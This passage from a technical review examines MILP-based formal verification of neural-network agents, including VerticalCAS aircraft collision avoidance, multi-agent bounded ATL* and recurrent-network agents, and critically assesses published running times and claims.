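The running times support this explanation. With constant CL1500 advice, the calculation above gives h = −100.0 after nine seconds from a climb rate of −39.0, −99.5 from −39.5 and −95.0 from −40.0. All three would be violations, since h has to be below −100. The sequential search finds other violations of this kind in about half a second, but here it took between 170 and 464 seconds, so the advice probably changes on some of these paths.

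Every mode timed out on the case with a climb rate of −43.5 ft/s, but this case is the least relevant to the aircraft. The rate equals −2,610 ft/min, and Julian and Kochenderfer define VerticalCAS only for rates between −2,500 and 2,500 ft/min. The time-outs show a limit of the solver, but an answer would have described how the networks behave outside their intended range.

### The conference and journal results

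The 2020 tests ran on a similar computer (3.4 GHz Intel Core i7-6700), with an older version of Gurobi and a two-hour time limit. They covered four climb rates and up to six steps. The next table compares the times from the two sets of tests at a climb rate of −19.5 ft/s.

| Steps | Monolithic, 2020 (s) | Monolithic, journal (s) | Sequential, 2020 (s) | Sequential, journal (s) | Parallel, 2020 (s) | Parallel, journal (s) |
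|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 | 0.10 | 5.4 | 0.10 | 2.9 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 23.3 | 0.12 | 26.1 | 0.13 | 10.7 | 0.15 |
| 4 | over 7,200 | 0.14 | 110 | 0.26 | 39.6 | 0.27 |
| 5 | over 7,200 | 0.16 | 434 | 0.58 | 146 | 0.60 |
| 6 | over 7,200 | 0.18 | 2,174 | 1.63 | 797 | 1.67 |

For four steps, the monolithic encoding became at least 50,000 times as fast. The main cause is probably the improved encoding, which leaves out networks that cannot apply and keeps the bounds on accelerations and states tight. Both versions of the encoding used symbolic bounds inside the networks, so the gain came mainly from the constraints that connect one step to the next. The small difference in hardware cannot explain the speedup, and a newer version of the solver is unlikely to account for much of it.

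The two encodings are equivalent in theory, but their ranking depended on how well the tool computed bounds. In 2020, Akintunde and colleagues called the parallel compositional search the best method overall and the monolithic encoding the worst. The journal version reverses this ranking for VerticalCAS, but the compositional encoding still performs better on Frozen Lake, where the monolithic bounds are loose. These results don't show that either encoding is better in general.

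### Does parallel search help?

In 2020, the sequential search was about twice as fast as the parallel search for all eight counterexamples. For example, with a starting climb rate of −22.5 and three steps, it took 0.99 seconds and the parallel search took 1.72. Akintunde and colleagues explain that the first program the sequential search tried had a solution, so the extra workers only added overhead. They still conclude in both versions that the parallel algorithm offers "considerable advantages over its sequential counterpart when searching for counterexamples", which the measurements do not support.

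The journal version shows the same pattern. When the sequential search found a violation in half a second or less, the parallel search was usually a little slower. In Frozen Lake, the sequential search took 0.38 seconds to find the ten-step counterexample to the goal requirement, and the parallel search took 0.46 seconds.

The order in which the tool tries the paths may have favoured the sequential search. A pilot who always uses the weakest acceleration is the most likely to come too close, so a tool that tries this path first finds the violation at once. If the only violation lay on one of the last paths, eight workers could reach it sooner, but the tests include no clear example of this.

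In 2020, parallel search made proofs up to three times as fast. In the journal version, it helped only in the hard cases near −40 ft/s, where many programs reached the solver. In those cases it was 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast as the sequential search, a modest gain for eight workers on a four-core processor. At −40.5 ft/s and ten steps, the parallel search finished within the hour and the sequential search did not, but the monolithic encoding took less than half as long as the parallel search.

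The compositional encoding itself has a clearer advantage for some violations. Across the 120 combinations of climb rate and bound, the parallel search beat the monolithic encoding in nine, all with starting descents of at least 39 ft/s. The largest gain was at a climb rate of −40.5 ft/s and a bound of nine steps, where the time fell from 59 seconds to half a second. The sequential search was just as fast there, so the gain came from splitting the problem into separate paths rather than from solving them in parallel.

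### What the proofs cover

Each VerticalCAS proof covers a four-foot range of starting altitudes and a single starting value for every other variable, so the results for climb rates of −19.5 and −22.5 do not cover −21. VerticalCAS as a whole allows the intruder to be up to 3,000 feet above or below, with τ anywhere from 0 to 40 and any of nine previous advisories.

Within these limits, the results are exact. For a starting climb rate of −19.5, the ten proofs together show that the ownship is more than 100 feet above or below the intruder at the end of each of the first ten seconds, whichever of the three accelerations the pilot chooses each second.

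But the experiments end at least 15 seconds before the aircraft lose their horizontal separation, so they don't show whether a near mid-air collision would occur.

Even a large violation may be harmless. With a starting climb rate of −37.5, the slowest pilot comes within about 42 feet of the intruder's altitude after five seconds, but is climbing at 26.9 ft/s by the eighth second. If the ownship kept climbing at that rate, it would be about 540 feet above the intruder when they lost horizontal separation.

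The compositional search would be impractical for all 25 seconds without removing the duplicate paths. Ten steps took 170 seconds, and if the time continued to triple with each step, 25 steps would take about 77 years. The monolithic encoding might manage 25 steps from an easy starting state, but Akintunde and colleagues report nothing beyond ten, and the sudden jump at −39.0 makes extrapolation unreliable.

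The same ten steps could cover the end of an encounter if the test began at τ = 10, but the starting states would then be hard to choose. A guarantee for the whole encounter would have to cover every altitude, climb rate and previous advisory that the system could have reached by then, and a larger starting region would loosen the bounds that the fast results depend on.

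## Neural perception, rule-based decisions and two aircraft, 2020

In the one-aircraft tests, only the ownship's pilot had choices to make, so "on some path the aircraft is safe" meant that this pilot could keep the ownship clear. With a second pilot, a safe path may exist only because the other pilot cooperates, so a requirement has to specify who controls which choices.

Later in 2020, Akintunde and colleagues introduced a model in which several agents make their own choices, and a logic for expressing what a group of them can bring about. They tested it on VCAS[2], in which the intruder no longer flies level. Each aircraft has its own VerticalCAS and a pilot who responds to its advice.

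### A network that perceives and rules that decide

In the earlier model, a neural network chose the agent's action. In the new one, which Akintunde and colleagues call a neural interpreted system, the network only gathers information, and ordinary programmed rules determine what the agent may do. Their example is a self-driving car that uses a network to interpret camera images and a conventional program to choose the steering angle.

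| Part of the model | Role | In VCAS[2] |
|---|---|---|
| Private state | what an agent stores about itself | the aircraft's climb rate |
| Percept | the latest output of the agent's network | the latest advisory |
| Rules | the list of actions open to the agent | the accelerations that fit the advisory |
| Environment state | the situation outside the agents | h, τ and both climb rates |

The private state and the percept form the agent's local state. The rules depend only on this local state and always allow at least one action. If they allow several, the agent may take any of them.

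The system repeats the following cycle:

1. Every agent chooses an action that its rules permit, and so does the environment.
2. All the actions take effect at once. They determine each agent's new private state and the new state of the environment.
3. Each agent's network computes a new percept from the new environment state, the new private state and the old percept.

Every function in the cycle has to be piecewise-linear. The old percept is an input to the last step because the previous advisory determines which VerticalCAS network runs.

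Once all the agents have chosen their actions, the next state is fixed, so the branching comes from the choices of identifiable agents rather than from an environment that returns several possible outcomes. In VCAS[2], the environment's only action does nothing, so all the branching comes from the two pilots.

If a_own and a_int are the two accelerations, the relative altitude one second later is:

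h′ = h − (ḣ_own − ḣ_int) − (a_own − a_int)/2

Suppose the intruder is 90 feet above the ownship and climbing at 5 ft/s, while the ownship descends at 5 ft/s. The ownship's pilot accelerates downwards at 3 ft/s² and the intruder's pilot upwards at 3 ft/s². After one second, the intruder's height above the ownship, h, is 90 + 10 + 3 = 103 feet, and the climb rates are −8 ft/s for the ownship and 8 ft/s for the intruder. The ownship's network then receives h, its own climb rate, the intruder's climb rate and the remaining time τ. The intruder's network receives the same inputs, but with h = −103 and the climb rates exchanged.

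Akintunde and colleagues allow each pilot at most two accelerations per advisory, chosen from 0, ±3, ±7.33, ±9.33, ±9.7 and ±11.7 ft/s². They do not state which values belong to which advisory, but ±3 fits only "Clear of Conflict", which allows up to g/8, or about 4 ft/s². The larger values differ from those in the one-aircraft tests, where the pilot chose between g/4 (8.05 ft/s²) and g/3 (10.73 ft/s²), so the two sets of results are for slightly different pilots.

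The term "percept" also applies only loosely in VCAS[2]. The networks receive exact altitudes and climb rates, not sensor readings, and they output advice on what to do. The experiment did not test an agent that perceives its surroundings through a network, although the model can describe one. Work on camera images came later.

### What one pilot can ensure

The requirements are formulas in a bounded version of alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), a logic about the abilities of groups of agents. Akintunde and colleagues call their version bounded ATL*. It has two temporal operators, where Γ stands for any group of agents:

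- ⟪Γ⟫X^k φ: the agents in Γ can bring about φ at step k, whatever the other agents do.
- ⟦Γ⟧X^k φ: the agents in Γ cannot prevent φ at step k, if the other agents respond suitably.

For a single step, ⟪Γ⟫ requires that Γ have one choice of actions that makes φ true whatever the others choose. ⟦Γ⟧ requires that for every choice by Γ, the others have some choice that makes φ true. Akintunde and colleagues also paraphrase ⟦Γ⟧ as meaning that φ will hold whatever Γ does, which is too strong, because φ may depend on how the other agents respond.

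For example, suppose an intruder starts 48 feet above the ownship, again with climb rates of 5 and −5 ft/s. The ownship's pilot must accelerate downwards and the intruder's pilot upwards for two seconds, each at either 7.33 or 9.33 ft/s². The aircraft are safe if they are more than 100 feet apart vertically after two seconds.

| Ownship, both seconds | Intruder, both seconds | h after two seconds (ft) |
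|---|---|---|
| 7.33 | 7.33 | 97.3 |
| 7.33 | 9.33 | 101.3 |
| 9.33 | 7.33 | 101.3 |
| 9.33 | 9.33 | 105.3 |

The aircraft are not safe on all paths, since they end up too close if both pilots accelerate gently. But ⟪own⟫X^2 safe holds, because an ownship pilot who always chooses an acceleration of 9.33 gains enough distance whatever the intruder does.

The two operators differ when the pilots need to coordinate. Suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude and each pilot has to move 60 feet up or down in the next second. They end up 120 feet apart if they go in opposite directions, and stay level if they go in the same direction. ⟦int⟧X safe holds, because whichever way the intruder goes, the ownship can go the other way. But ⟪own⟫X safe fails, because neither direction is safe against both of the intruder's options.

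In VCAS[2], the requirement ⟪own⟫X^k safe implies ⟦int⟧X^k safe, because the intruder cannot prevent safety if ownship can ensure it. The example shows that the converse is false.

The logic includes the two operators of bounded CTL, because if Γ contains every agent and the environment, ⟪Γ⟫X means "on some path" and ⟦Γ⟧X means "on all paths". It also has a bounded "until". One formula uses it to require that the ownship can bring the aircraft more than 100 feet apart within five seconds and keep its descent rate below some limit until then.

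### Acting on information the pilot lacks

An agent's rules use only its local state. A pilot in VCAS[2] has the aircraft's own climb rate and the latest advisory, but not h, τ or the other aircraft's climb rate. The formal definition of "the ownship can ensure safety" is much weaker than this suggests, because it does not require the pilot to have a plan based on the climb rate and the advisory alone.

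Akintunde and colleagues define a strategy as a function from an agent's local state to a set of permitted actions. The agent may take any action from the set, and may take different ones in two situations with the same local state. The set may contain every permitted action, so a strategy need not restrict the agent at all. Therefore, ⟪own⟫X^k safe holds whenever a pilot who could see the entire state of the system could ensure safety.

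Suppose that, in the example with two aircraft at the same altitude, the intruder moves up or down in the first second and the ownship has to move in the next. The formula ⟪own⟫X^2 safe now holds, because the ownship can go the opposite way. But if the advisory is the same in both cases, its pilot can't tell which way that is and will sometimes guess wrong.

*Reasoning about Memoryless Strategies under Partial Observability and Unconditional Fairness Constraints* (Busard, Pecheur and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the problem with a card game. The game has three cards. The ace beats the king, the king beats the queen, and the queen beats the ace. The dealer gives the player one card, keeps another and leaves the third face down on the table. The player may keep the card or swap it for the one on the table, and wins if the card they end up with beats the dealer's.

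A player who could see the dealer's card would always win. Holding an ace, this player would keep it against a king and swap it for the king against a queen. A real player who holds an ace cannot tell these cases apart, so they must either keep it in both or swap it in both, and either choice loses in one case.

A strategy is uniform if it chooses the same action in all situations that the agent cannot distinguish. The player has no uniform strategy that always wins, but can ensure a win under the definition that Akintunde and colleagues use.

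Akintunde and colleagues took this definition from MCMAS, a model checker for systems of several agents without neural networks. Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi (2015), in *MCMAS*, acknowledge that it allows "guessing" and consider uniform strategies more meaningful for questions about ability. MCMAS supports both kinds, but Lomuscio and colleagues reserve the phrase "has a strategy to enforce" for uniform strategies. When strategies need not be uniform, they read the operator more cautiously, to mean that the other agents cannot make the condition false. Akintunde and colleagues use this weaker definition, which does not require uniformity, but still describe ⟪own⟫X^k safe as the ownship having a strategy.

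If ⟪own⟫X^k safe fails, even a pilot who sees everything could not ensure safety with the permitted accelerations, so a real pilot could not either. If it holds, a real pilot may still lack the information needed to choose correctly, including the starting altitude. The requirement must hold for every permitted starting altitude, but the definition lets the pilot act differently at 88 and at 92 feet, even though the climb rate and the advisory are the same.

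A positive answer to ⟦int⟧X^k safe rests on assuming even more about the ownship, namely that its pilot can respond to the intruder's acceleration in the same second the intruder chooses it, before that acceleration has any visible effect.

Sometimes the hidden information makes no difference. In the example with accelerations of 7.33 and 9.33, always choosing 9.33 is a uniform strategy that works. Information about the other aircraft is more likely to matter when the two aircraft are almost level, because the safe direction then depends on which is higher.

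The weaker definition makes verification much simpler because it lets Akintunde and colleagues prove that ⟪Γ⟫X^k is the same as applying ⟪Γ⟫X k times, so they can encode one step at a time. Uniform strategies can't be broken into single steps like this, since an action in one branch also fixes the action in every branch that looks the same to the agent. According to Pilecki, Bednarczyk and Jamroga, in *Synthesis and Verification of Uniform Strategies for Multi-Agent Systems*, this makes model checking harder even for systems with finitely many states. Model checking takes linear time if agents see everything, but with uniform strategies it is NP-complete for formulas with a single ⟪Γ⟫ operator.

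Pilecki and colleagues' algorithm for finite systems tries one uniform strategy at a time and checks whether it succeeds on all paths. The MILP method could check a given strategy in the same way. For example, if the rules gave the ownship's pilot only the harder acceleration, "on all paths the aircraft are safe" would be a guarantee that a real pilot could use. Only the intruder would then have a choice, so the compositional encoding would need at most 2^k programs for k steps, or 32 for five steps. Akintunde and colleagues did not test this.

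### Encoding the choices of two sides

Both encodings extend those for bounded CTL and treat "and" and "or" as before. Let m be the number of combinations of actions available to the group Γ, and n the number available to the other agents. The constraints C_ij(x, y) require y to be the next state after x if Γ takes its i-th combination and the others take their j-th.

In the monolithic encoding, the rules for one step are:

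- **⟪Γ⟫X φ:** add m binary variables that sum to 1, one for each combination open to Γ. If the i-th is 1, the constraints C_i1(x, y₁) to C_in(x, y_n) all apply. Include n copies of the constraints for φ, one for each of the states y₁ to y_n.
- **⟦Γ⟧X φ:** for each of Γ's m combinations, add n binary variables that sum to 1, one for each response. The variable that equals 1 selects the response j, and C_ij(x, y_i) applies. Include m copies of the constraints for φ, one for each of the states y₁ to y_m.

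The solver thus chooses Γ's actions in one case and the others' responses in the other.

The compositional encoding creates a separate program for each way of making these choices. If φ itself needs N programs, the numbers are:

| Formula | Choices that define a program | Number of programs |
|---|---|---|
| ⟪Γ⟫X φ | one combination for Γ, and a program for φ in each of the n next states | m · N^n |
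| ⟦Γ⟧X φ | for each of Γ's m combinations, one response and one program for φ | (n · N)^m |

As before, the algorithm searches for a violation, so it encodes the negation of the requirement. Negation swaps the operators ⟪⟫ and ⟦⟧ but keeps the group inside them. To verify ⟪own⟫X^k safe, the algorithm searches for a state in which ⟦own⟧X^k unsafe holds. To verify ⟦int⟧X^k safe, it searches for a state in which ⟪int⟫X^k unsafe holds.

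Each pilot has two accelerations, so m and n are both 2. The condition "unsafe" needs one program, because it only requires h ≤ 100 and h ≥ −100. The number of programs for k steps, N(k), therefore starts from N(0) = 1 and grows as follows:

Ownship can ensure safety: N(k) = (2 · N(k − 1))²

Intruder cannot prevent safety: N(k) = 2 · N(k − 1)²

| Steps | Programs for ⟪own⟫X^k safe | Programs for ⟦int⟧X^k safe | Next states in each program |
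|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 64 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 16,384 | 128 | 14 |
| 4 | 1,073,741,824 | 32,768 | 30 |
| 5 | about 4.6 × 10^18 | 2,147,483,648 | 62 |

With one step, each of the four programs for the ownship's requirement corresponds to a rule by which the intruder might respond: always accelerate gently, always accelerate hard, do the same as the ownship, or do the opposite. The requirement fails if any of these rules leads to an unsafe state whichever acceleration the ownship chooses. With more steps, the rule must also cover everything that might have happened before, so the exponent in the number of programs doubles with each step.

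As with one aircraft, the search can stop at the first program that has a solution, and tight bounds can rule out others before they reach the solver. But the tool still has to generate the programs, and generating a billion of them is impractical.

The monolithic encoding grows much more slowly than the compositional one. For five steps, it produces one program with 62 next states, as many as a single compositional program contains, plus binary variables for the choices.

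That program can still be very large. With one aircraft, one copy of the networks per step was enough. In a neural interpreted system, the networks run after the aircraft have moved, so every next state needs its own copy for each pilot. Each VCAS[2] network has seven hidden layers of 45 units, 315 in total, compared with 100 in the one-aircraft tests. Including all nine networks for both pilots takes 5,670 hidden units per next state, or more than 350,000 for 62 next states. If the previous advisories are known, each pilot needs only one network, and the total falls to about 39,000.

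### Complexity with many agents

Akintunde and colleagues prove that verification against bounded ATL* is PSPACE-hard and in coNEXPTIME, the same bounds as for bounded CTL. The lower bound carries over because bounded ATL* includes bounded CTL, and the upper bound carries over because the monolithic program is still at most exponentially large.

The monolithic program also grows with the number of agents, because it lists every combination of their actions, even for a simple "on all paths" safety requirement. If each of 20 agents has two actions, a single step has more than a million combinations. Verifying such requirements is coNP-complete for a single agent, but Akintunde and colleagues could not derive this result for an arbitrary number of agents from their encoding.

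They left open whether, whenever a violation exists, at least one starts from a state that can be written in polynomially many digits. If so, they note, the full problem is PSPACE-complete and bounded safety is coNP-complete for any number of agents.

If a violation exists, there appears to be one whose starting state can be written with polynomially many digits. A violation fixes the relevant choices at every point in the tree and which hidden units are on. Every later state is then a linear function of the starting state, so every condition becomes a linear inequality in the starting state's numbers. There may be exponentially many inequalities, but if they have a solution, they have one that is determined by a subset no larger than the number of variables. Each inequality describes at most k steps, so its coefficients have polynomially many digits, and so does the solution. This assumes,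 as the earlier proofs do, that the size of the input grows in proportion to k.

If a system may contain any number of agents, it is impossible even to list them. In *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2023), Kouvaros describes the usual remedy for agents without networks, which is to find a cutoff, a number of agents that is enough to check. He named an extension to agents with neural perception as future work. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2024) reduces the problem to neural interpreted systems with a bounded number of agents and applies the method to a social dilemma game about guarding.

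### The test on VCAS[2]

Akintunde and colleagues extended VenMAS to several agents and tested four groups of starting states. In each, the ownship descends at 5 ft/s, the intruder climbs at 5 ft/s, τ is 25 and both previous advisories are "Clear of Conflict". The intruder's relative altitude is within two feet of −30, 10, 50 or 90 feet, so the aircraft start inside the band where |h| is at most 100. The requirements therefore concern whether the aircraft can leave the band rather than whether they can stay out of it.

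When the intruder starts 10, 50 or 90 feet above the ownship, the aircraft are already moving apart because the intruder is climbing. When it starts 30 feet below, the aircraft would be level after three seconds if neither pilot accelerated.

The table gives the monolithic encoding's times for ⟪own⟫X^k safe, in seconds. Every question had a limit of one hour.

| Steps | −30 ft | 10 ft | 50 ft | 90 ft |
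|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 4.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 303 | 994 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 4 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| 5 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 9.63 | 9.22 |

The times for ⟦int⟧X^k safe were almost the same, except that three steps from −30 feet took 907 seconds instead of 303. For both requirements, five steps from 50 or 90 feet took less than ten seconds, but no method finished four steps from −30 or 10 feet within the hour.

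The compositional encoding did not finish four steps from any of the starting positions. Its sequential times for two and three steps, in seconds, follow the number of programs closely in some columns:

| Requirement | Steps | Programs | −30 ft | 10 ft | 50 ft | 90 ft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟪own⟫X^2 safe | 2 | 64 | 1.29 | 3.16 | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| ⟦int⟧X^2 safe | 2 | 8 | 1.17 | 2.99 | 5.66 | 5.76 |
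| ⟪own⟫X^3 safe | 3 | 16,384 | 59.5 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |
| ⟦int⟧X^3 safe | 3 | 128 | 22.1 | 1,824 | 214 | 310 |

From 50 and 90 feet with two steps, the ownship's requirement has eight times as many programs as the intruder's and took a little over seven times as long. From 90 feet with three steps, the intruder's requirement took about 2.4 seconds per program. At that rate, the ownship's 16,384 programs would take about 11 hours.

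The parallel search was about three times as fast as the sequential search when the sequential search apparently had to work through the whole set. For the ownship's requirement from 90 feet with two steps, it took 13.9 seconds instead of 42.6. It was slower from −30 feet with three steps, taking 104 seconds instead of 59.

### Explaining the times

Akintunde and colleagues attribute the difference in speed between the encodings to whether there was a violation. From 50 and 90 feet there was none, and they suggest that showing a single program with tight bounds has no solution is faster than showing this for many programs. From −30 and 10 feet, they suggest the compositional search was faster because it could stop at the first program with a solution.

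This explanation fits most of the results, but not all. For the ownship's requirement from 10 feet with three steps, the monolithic encoding finished in 994 seconds and both compositional searches ran out of time. From −30 feet with two steps, the monolithic encoding was also faster. When the aircraft start near 50 feet, a safety violation one second later is unavoidable, because h would be at most 73.7 even if both pilots accelerated apart at 11.7 ft/s².

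The monolithic encoding was much slower from −30 and 10 feet, which the answers alone also do not explain. A likely reason is that the aircraft are at nearly the same altitude there, so a small difference can change which one should climb. The networks may then produce several different advisories over the possible states, and the program has to cover all of them, which loosens its bounds. From 50 and 90 feet, the intruder is clearly above the ownship, so there is less doubt about which aircraft should climb.

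The times also raise a question about the order of events. In the published model, the networks run at the end of the cycle, so both pilots spend the first second responding to "Clear of Conflict". Both can choose from the same accelerations, and if the intruder chooses the lowest, h cannot increase by more than 10 feet. Starting from 88 feet, h is then at most 98, so both requirements should fail after one step even from the 90-foot position.

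In the one-aircraft model, the pilot responds to a new advisory in the same second it is issued. With that order, advice to descend and climb could separate the aircraft in time. The sequential search for one step took 0.32 to 0.37 seconds from the other three positions. From 90 feet it took 0.97 seconds for the ownship's requirement, which has four programs, and 0.57 seconds for the intruder's, which has two. The longer times suggest that the search found no violation from 90 feet and had to examine every program, as it would if the tool computed the advice first. This is only indirect evidence, but any difference between the tool's model and the published one matters, because a proof covers only the tool's model.

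In either order, the test covers at most five of the 25 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, which is even less of an encounter than the one-aircraft tests covered.

Akintunde and colleagues conclude that the method can verify small systems, but say scaling it is a challenge. The number of on-off choices grows quickly with the number of steps, and faster still with several agents. They also do not settle which encoding is better in general, and suggest developing rules of thumb for choosing one. No other tool could then verify such requirements for several agents with neural networks, so they had nothing to compare their times with. Three years later, Kouvaros, one of the method's four developers, still called scalability the main obstacle to verifying systems such as autonomous vehicles.

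## Agents with memory and properties without a time limit, 2019 to 2025

The agents in the earlier tests remember very little. VerticalCAS, for example, carries forward only its previous advisory. An agent that sees only part of its environment often needs more memory. If a pendulum controller can measure the angle but not the velocity, it has to compare the current angle with earlier ones to tell which way the pendulum is moving. Many agents use a recurrent network for this.

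In the simplest version, the agent's memory after step t, written h_t, depends on the latest observation x_t and the previous memory:

h_t = max(0, W x_t + V h_(t−1))

The matrices W and V come from training, and the memory starts at 0. Another matrix converts the memory into the agent's output. Each step is piecewise-linear, so a MILP can describe it.

### Unrolling a recurrent network

Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, introduced what they describe as the first method for verifying agents based on recurrent neural networks. They unroll the recurrent network into a feed-forward network that takes the first n observations together and has one layer for each step. Their tool, RNSVerify, encodes this network using the group's 2018 method for agents without memory. It can check whether a condition holds after k steps,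 or whether one condition holds until another does within k steps.

The program grows large because the agent acts at every step and the tool adds a new unrolled network for each action. The network for the eighth action starts again from the first observation and recomputes the memory that the earlier networks already computed. Eight steps therefore need 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 copies of the recurrent layer instead of eight.

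The feed-forward network also has to carry later observations forward until it uses them, because each layer receives values only from the layer before it. The fifth observation, for example, first passes through four layers. Over eight steps, this requires 84 extra groups of units. In a variant called "input on start", the network multiplies each observation by W at the beginning, so each group needs as many units as the memory has, which is 16 in the test. In "input on demand", the network carries the original observation, which is only two numbers. Akintunde and colleagues define all hidden units as ReLUs, but the units that carry observations forward have to be linear because a ReLU would replace a negative velocity with zero.

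| Steps | Variables, input on start | Variables, input on demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 273 | 273 |
| 2 | 736 | 620 |
| 4 | 2,494 | 1,590 |
| 8 | 11,130 | 4,970 |

The number of variables grows with the cube of the number of steps in both variants, but only linearly for the feed-forward agent of 2018.

The test used the same pendulum as in 2018, again starting upright or slightly to the right, with an agent that applies a torque of either −1 or 1. The pendulum must not be more than ε to the left after n steps. For ε = π/70 and three steps, RNSVerify found a violation. When the pendulum starts upright and at rest, the agent pushes left at every step, and the pendulum ends at θ = −0.046 with a velocity of −0.472. The exact equations give −0.046 and −0.473, which confirms the violation.

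This behaviour also seems to explain the running times. If the agent keeps pushing left, the exact equations show when the pendulum passes each threshold. The time with input on demand drops at exactly that step:

| ε | Step at which the pendulum passes ε | Time one step earlier (s) | Time at that step (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π/70 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| π/50 | 4 | 6.09 | 0.18 |
| π/30 | 5 | 5.36 | 0.29 |
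| π/10 | 8 | 31.93 | 0.69 |

From then on, every question took less than a second, up to the limit of eight steps. Akintunde and colleagues conclude that their tool "scales well with the number of steps", but these fast answers are probably all violations. The hardest proof appears to be the one for seven steps and π/10, which took 32 seconds with input on demand and 54 with input on start.

### Encoding the memory directly

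In 2023, Hosseini and Lomuscio removed the repetition by storing the memory after each step in its own variables, which the next step reuses. Eight steps need only eight copies of the recurrent layer, and the encoding doesn't have to hold any observation for a later step. This is in effect the 2018 chain of copies, with the agent's memory added to the state that passes from one copy to the next. The method also allows agents with several recurrent layers, and environments in which an action can have several outcomes.

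Hosseini and Lomuscio also gave a way to prove that a condition always holds, without a time limit. The method assumes that the environment may be in any state that satisfies the condition. It computes a set that includes everything the agent might remember, and uses this set to find every action the agent might take. If all these actions lead to states that satisfy the condition, and the starting states satisfy it too, the system can never violate it. The solver checks only one step, because the same argument applies to every later step.

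This method is sound but not complete. Suppose an aircraft must always stay more than 100 feet above another. An aircraft that is 101 feet above and descending quickly meets the requirement now but violates it a second later, whatever the agent advises. The check fails because of this state even if the system can never reach it. Hosseini and Lomuscio published the method in a three-page abstract without experiments.

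### Bounds first, then an exact program

In 2025, Hosseini and colleagues presented a method for verifying systems of several agents against full linear temporal logic (LTL). Each agent has its own network, memory and partial view of the environment. LTL formulas can combine and nest operators such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". A system satisfies a formula if every path does.

A solver can't always check the parts of a bounded formula separately. For example, "h > 100 or h < −100" may hold on every path even though neither half holds on every path, so the search for a violation needs a single program that includes the negations of both halves.

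The tool first tries bound propagation through time, which carries upper and lower bounds on the environment's state and the agents' memories from one step to the next. If these bounds do not establish the property, the tool uses recursive MILP, which gives an exact answer. Recursive MILP builds the program for step t by adding one copy of the system to the program for step t − 1. Before solving the program, the tool applies adaptive splitting, which uses the bounds to find hidden units that are always on or always off and removes their binary variables.

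Hosseini and colleagues illustrate this with a small recurrent network. It receives two new inputs at each step, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1, and computes:

y₁ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

z_t = max(0, y₁ − y₂ + z_(t−1)), with z₀ = 0

The output z must not exceed 2. Interval arithmetic gives a range of 0 to 1 for y₁ and 0 to 2 for y₂, so y₁ − y₂ appears to be as high as 1. The upper bound on z then rises by 1 at each step:

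| Step | Interval bounds on z | Exact value of z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 to 3 | 0 |

The bounds prove the requirement for two steps but not for the third. They combine the highest y₁, which needs x₂ = 1, with the lowest y₂, which needs x₂ = 0.

The exact program avoids this mistake. Since x₁ + x₂ is never negative, adaptive splitting replaces y₂ with x₁ + x₂ and drops the binary variable for y₂. Then y₁ − y₂ is −2x₁ if x₂ is at least x₁, and −x₁ − x₂ otherwise. Neither value is ever positive, so z stays at 0.

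Tighter bounds only postpone the problem. If y₁ has the linear upper bound (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2, as in the symbolic method that VenMAS uses, then y₁ − y₂ is at most 1/2. The bound on z then rises half as much per step, so it is tight enough for four steps but not for five.

### The speed-up on bounded properties

Hosseini and colleagues compared the three methods on Lunar Lander, a standard task in which an agent fires engines to land a spacecraft in unpredictable wind. The agent's network has two recurrent layers of 32 units. The lander's tilt must be less than a given angle after t steps. The table gives the times for an angle of π/30, with a limit of 10,000 seconds.

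| Steps | 2019 method (s) | 2023 method (s) | 2025 method (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | less than 0.1 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 7 | over 10,000 | 147.6 | 100.7 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

Hosseini and colleagues report an order-of-magnitude improvement over the best earlier method, but their measurements support this only for the shortest bounds. Across the three angles tested, the 2025 method was more than ten times as fast as the 2023 method only when bound propagation alone was enough to decide whether the property held. This was the case at one and two steps for all three angles, and at three steps for one angle. At ten steps, the 2025 method was 3.5 to 4 times as fast. At five steps, it was 150 to 170 times as fast as the 2019 method, but most of that gain came from encoding the memory directly. The 2023 times come from Hosseini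 and colleagues' own implementation of that method.

### Several agents

For several agents, Hosseini and colleagues used Simple Spread, in which two or four agents have to cover the same number of landmarks without colliding. Each agent's network has two recurrent layers of eight units, and the agents' starting positions can vary over the whole playing area. Although avoiding collisions is part of the task, neither of the requirements mentions it. They concern only whether the first agent is close to a landmark:

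- ξ: at every step up to t, the agent will be near a landmark again within t steps.
- χ: within t steps, the agent reaches a landmark and then stays near one for t steps.

The running time grew almost exponentially with t, which went up to 9. Hosseini and colleagues report that χ holds and ξ fails, but this is impossible under their definitions, because on any path that satisfies χ, the agent stays near a landmark long enough to satisfy ξ too. Swapping the two labels would resolve the contradiction for longer bounds, but not for t = 1, where both formulas require only that the agent be near a landmark at step 2 and so must have the same answer. The times give some idea of how long it takes to verify several agents, but the reported answers are unreliable.

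None of the experiments from 2019 to 2025 verifies that an agent avoids a collision. For aircraft systems, proofs of properties without a time limit came from other methods.

### Paths, lassos and invariants

A search over finitely many steps can settle some properties that have no time limit. A single path on which a condition fails at some step refutes the claim that the condition always holds. If every path meets the condition within k steps, then the condition eventually holds on every path. But a finite path that has not yet met the condition cannot refute "eventually", because the path may still meet it later.

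A lasso, which is a path that returns to a state it has already visited, can show that an "eventually" property fails. The system can repeat the loop forever, so if the condition never holds on the path, the system can run forever without meeting it. The agents' memories must return to their earlier values along with the environment, since an agent that remembers something different may act differently the next time.

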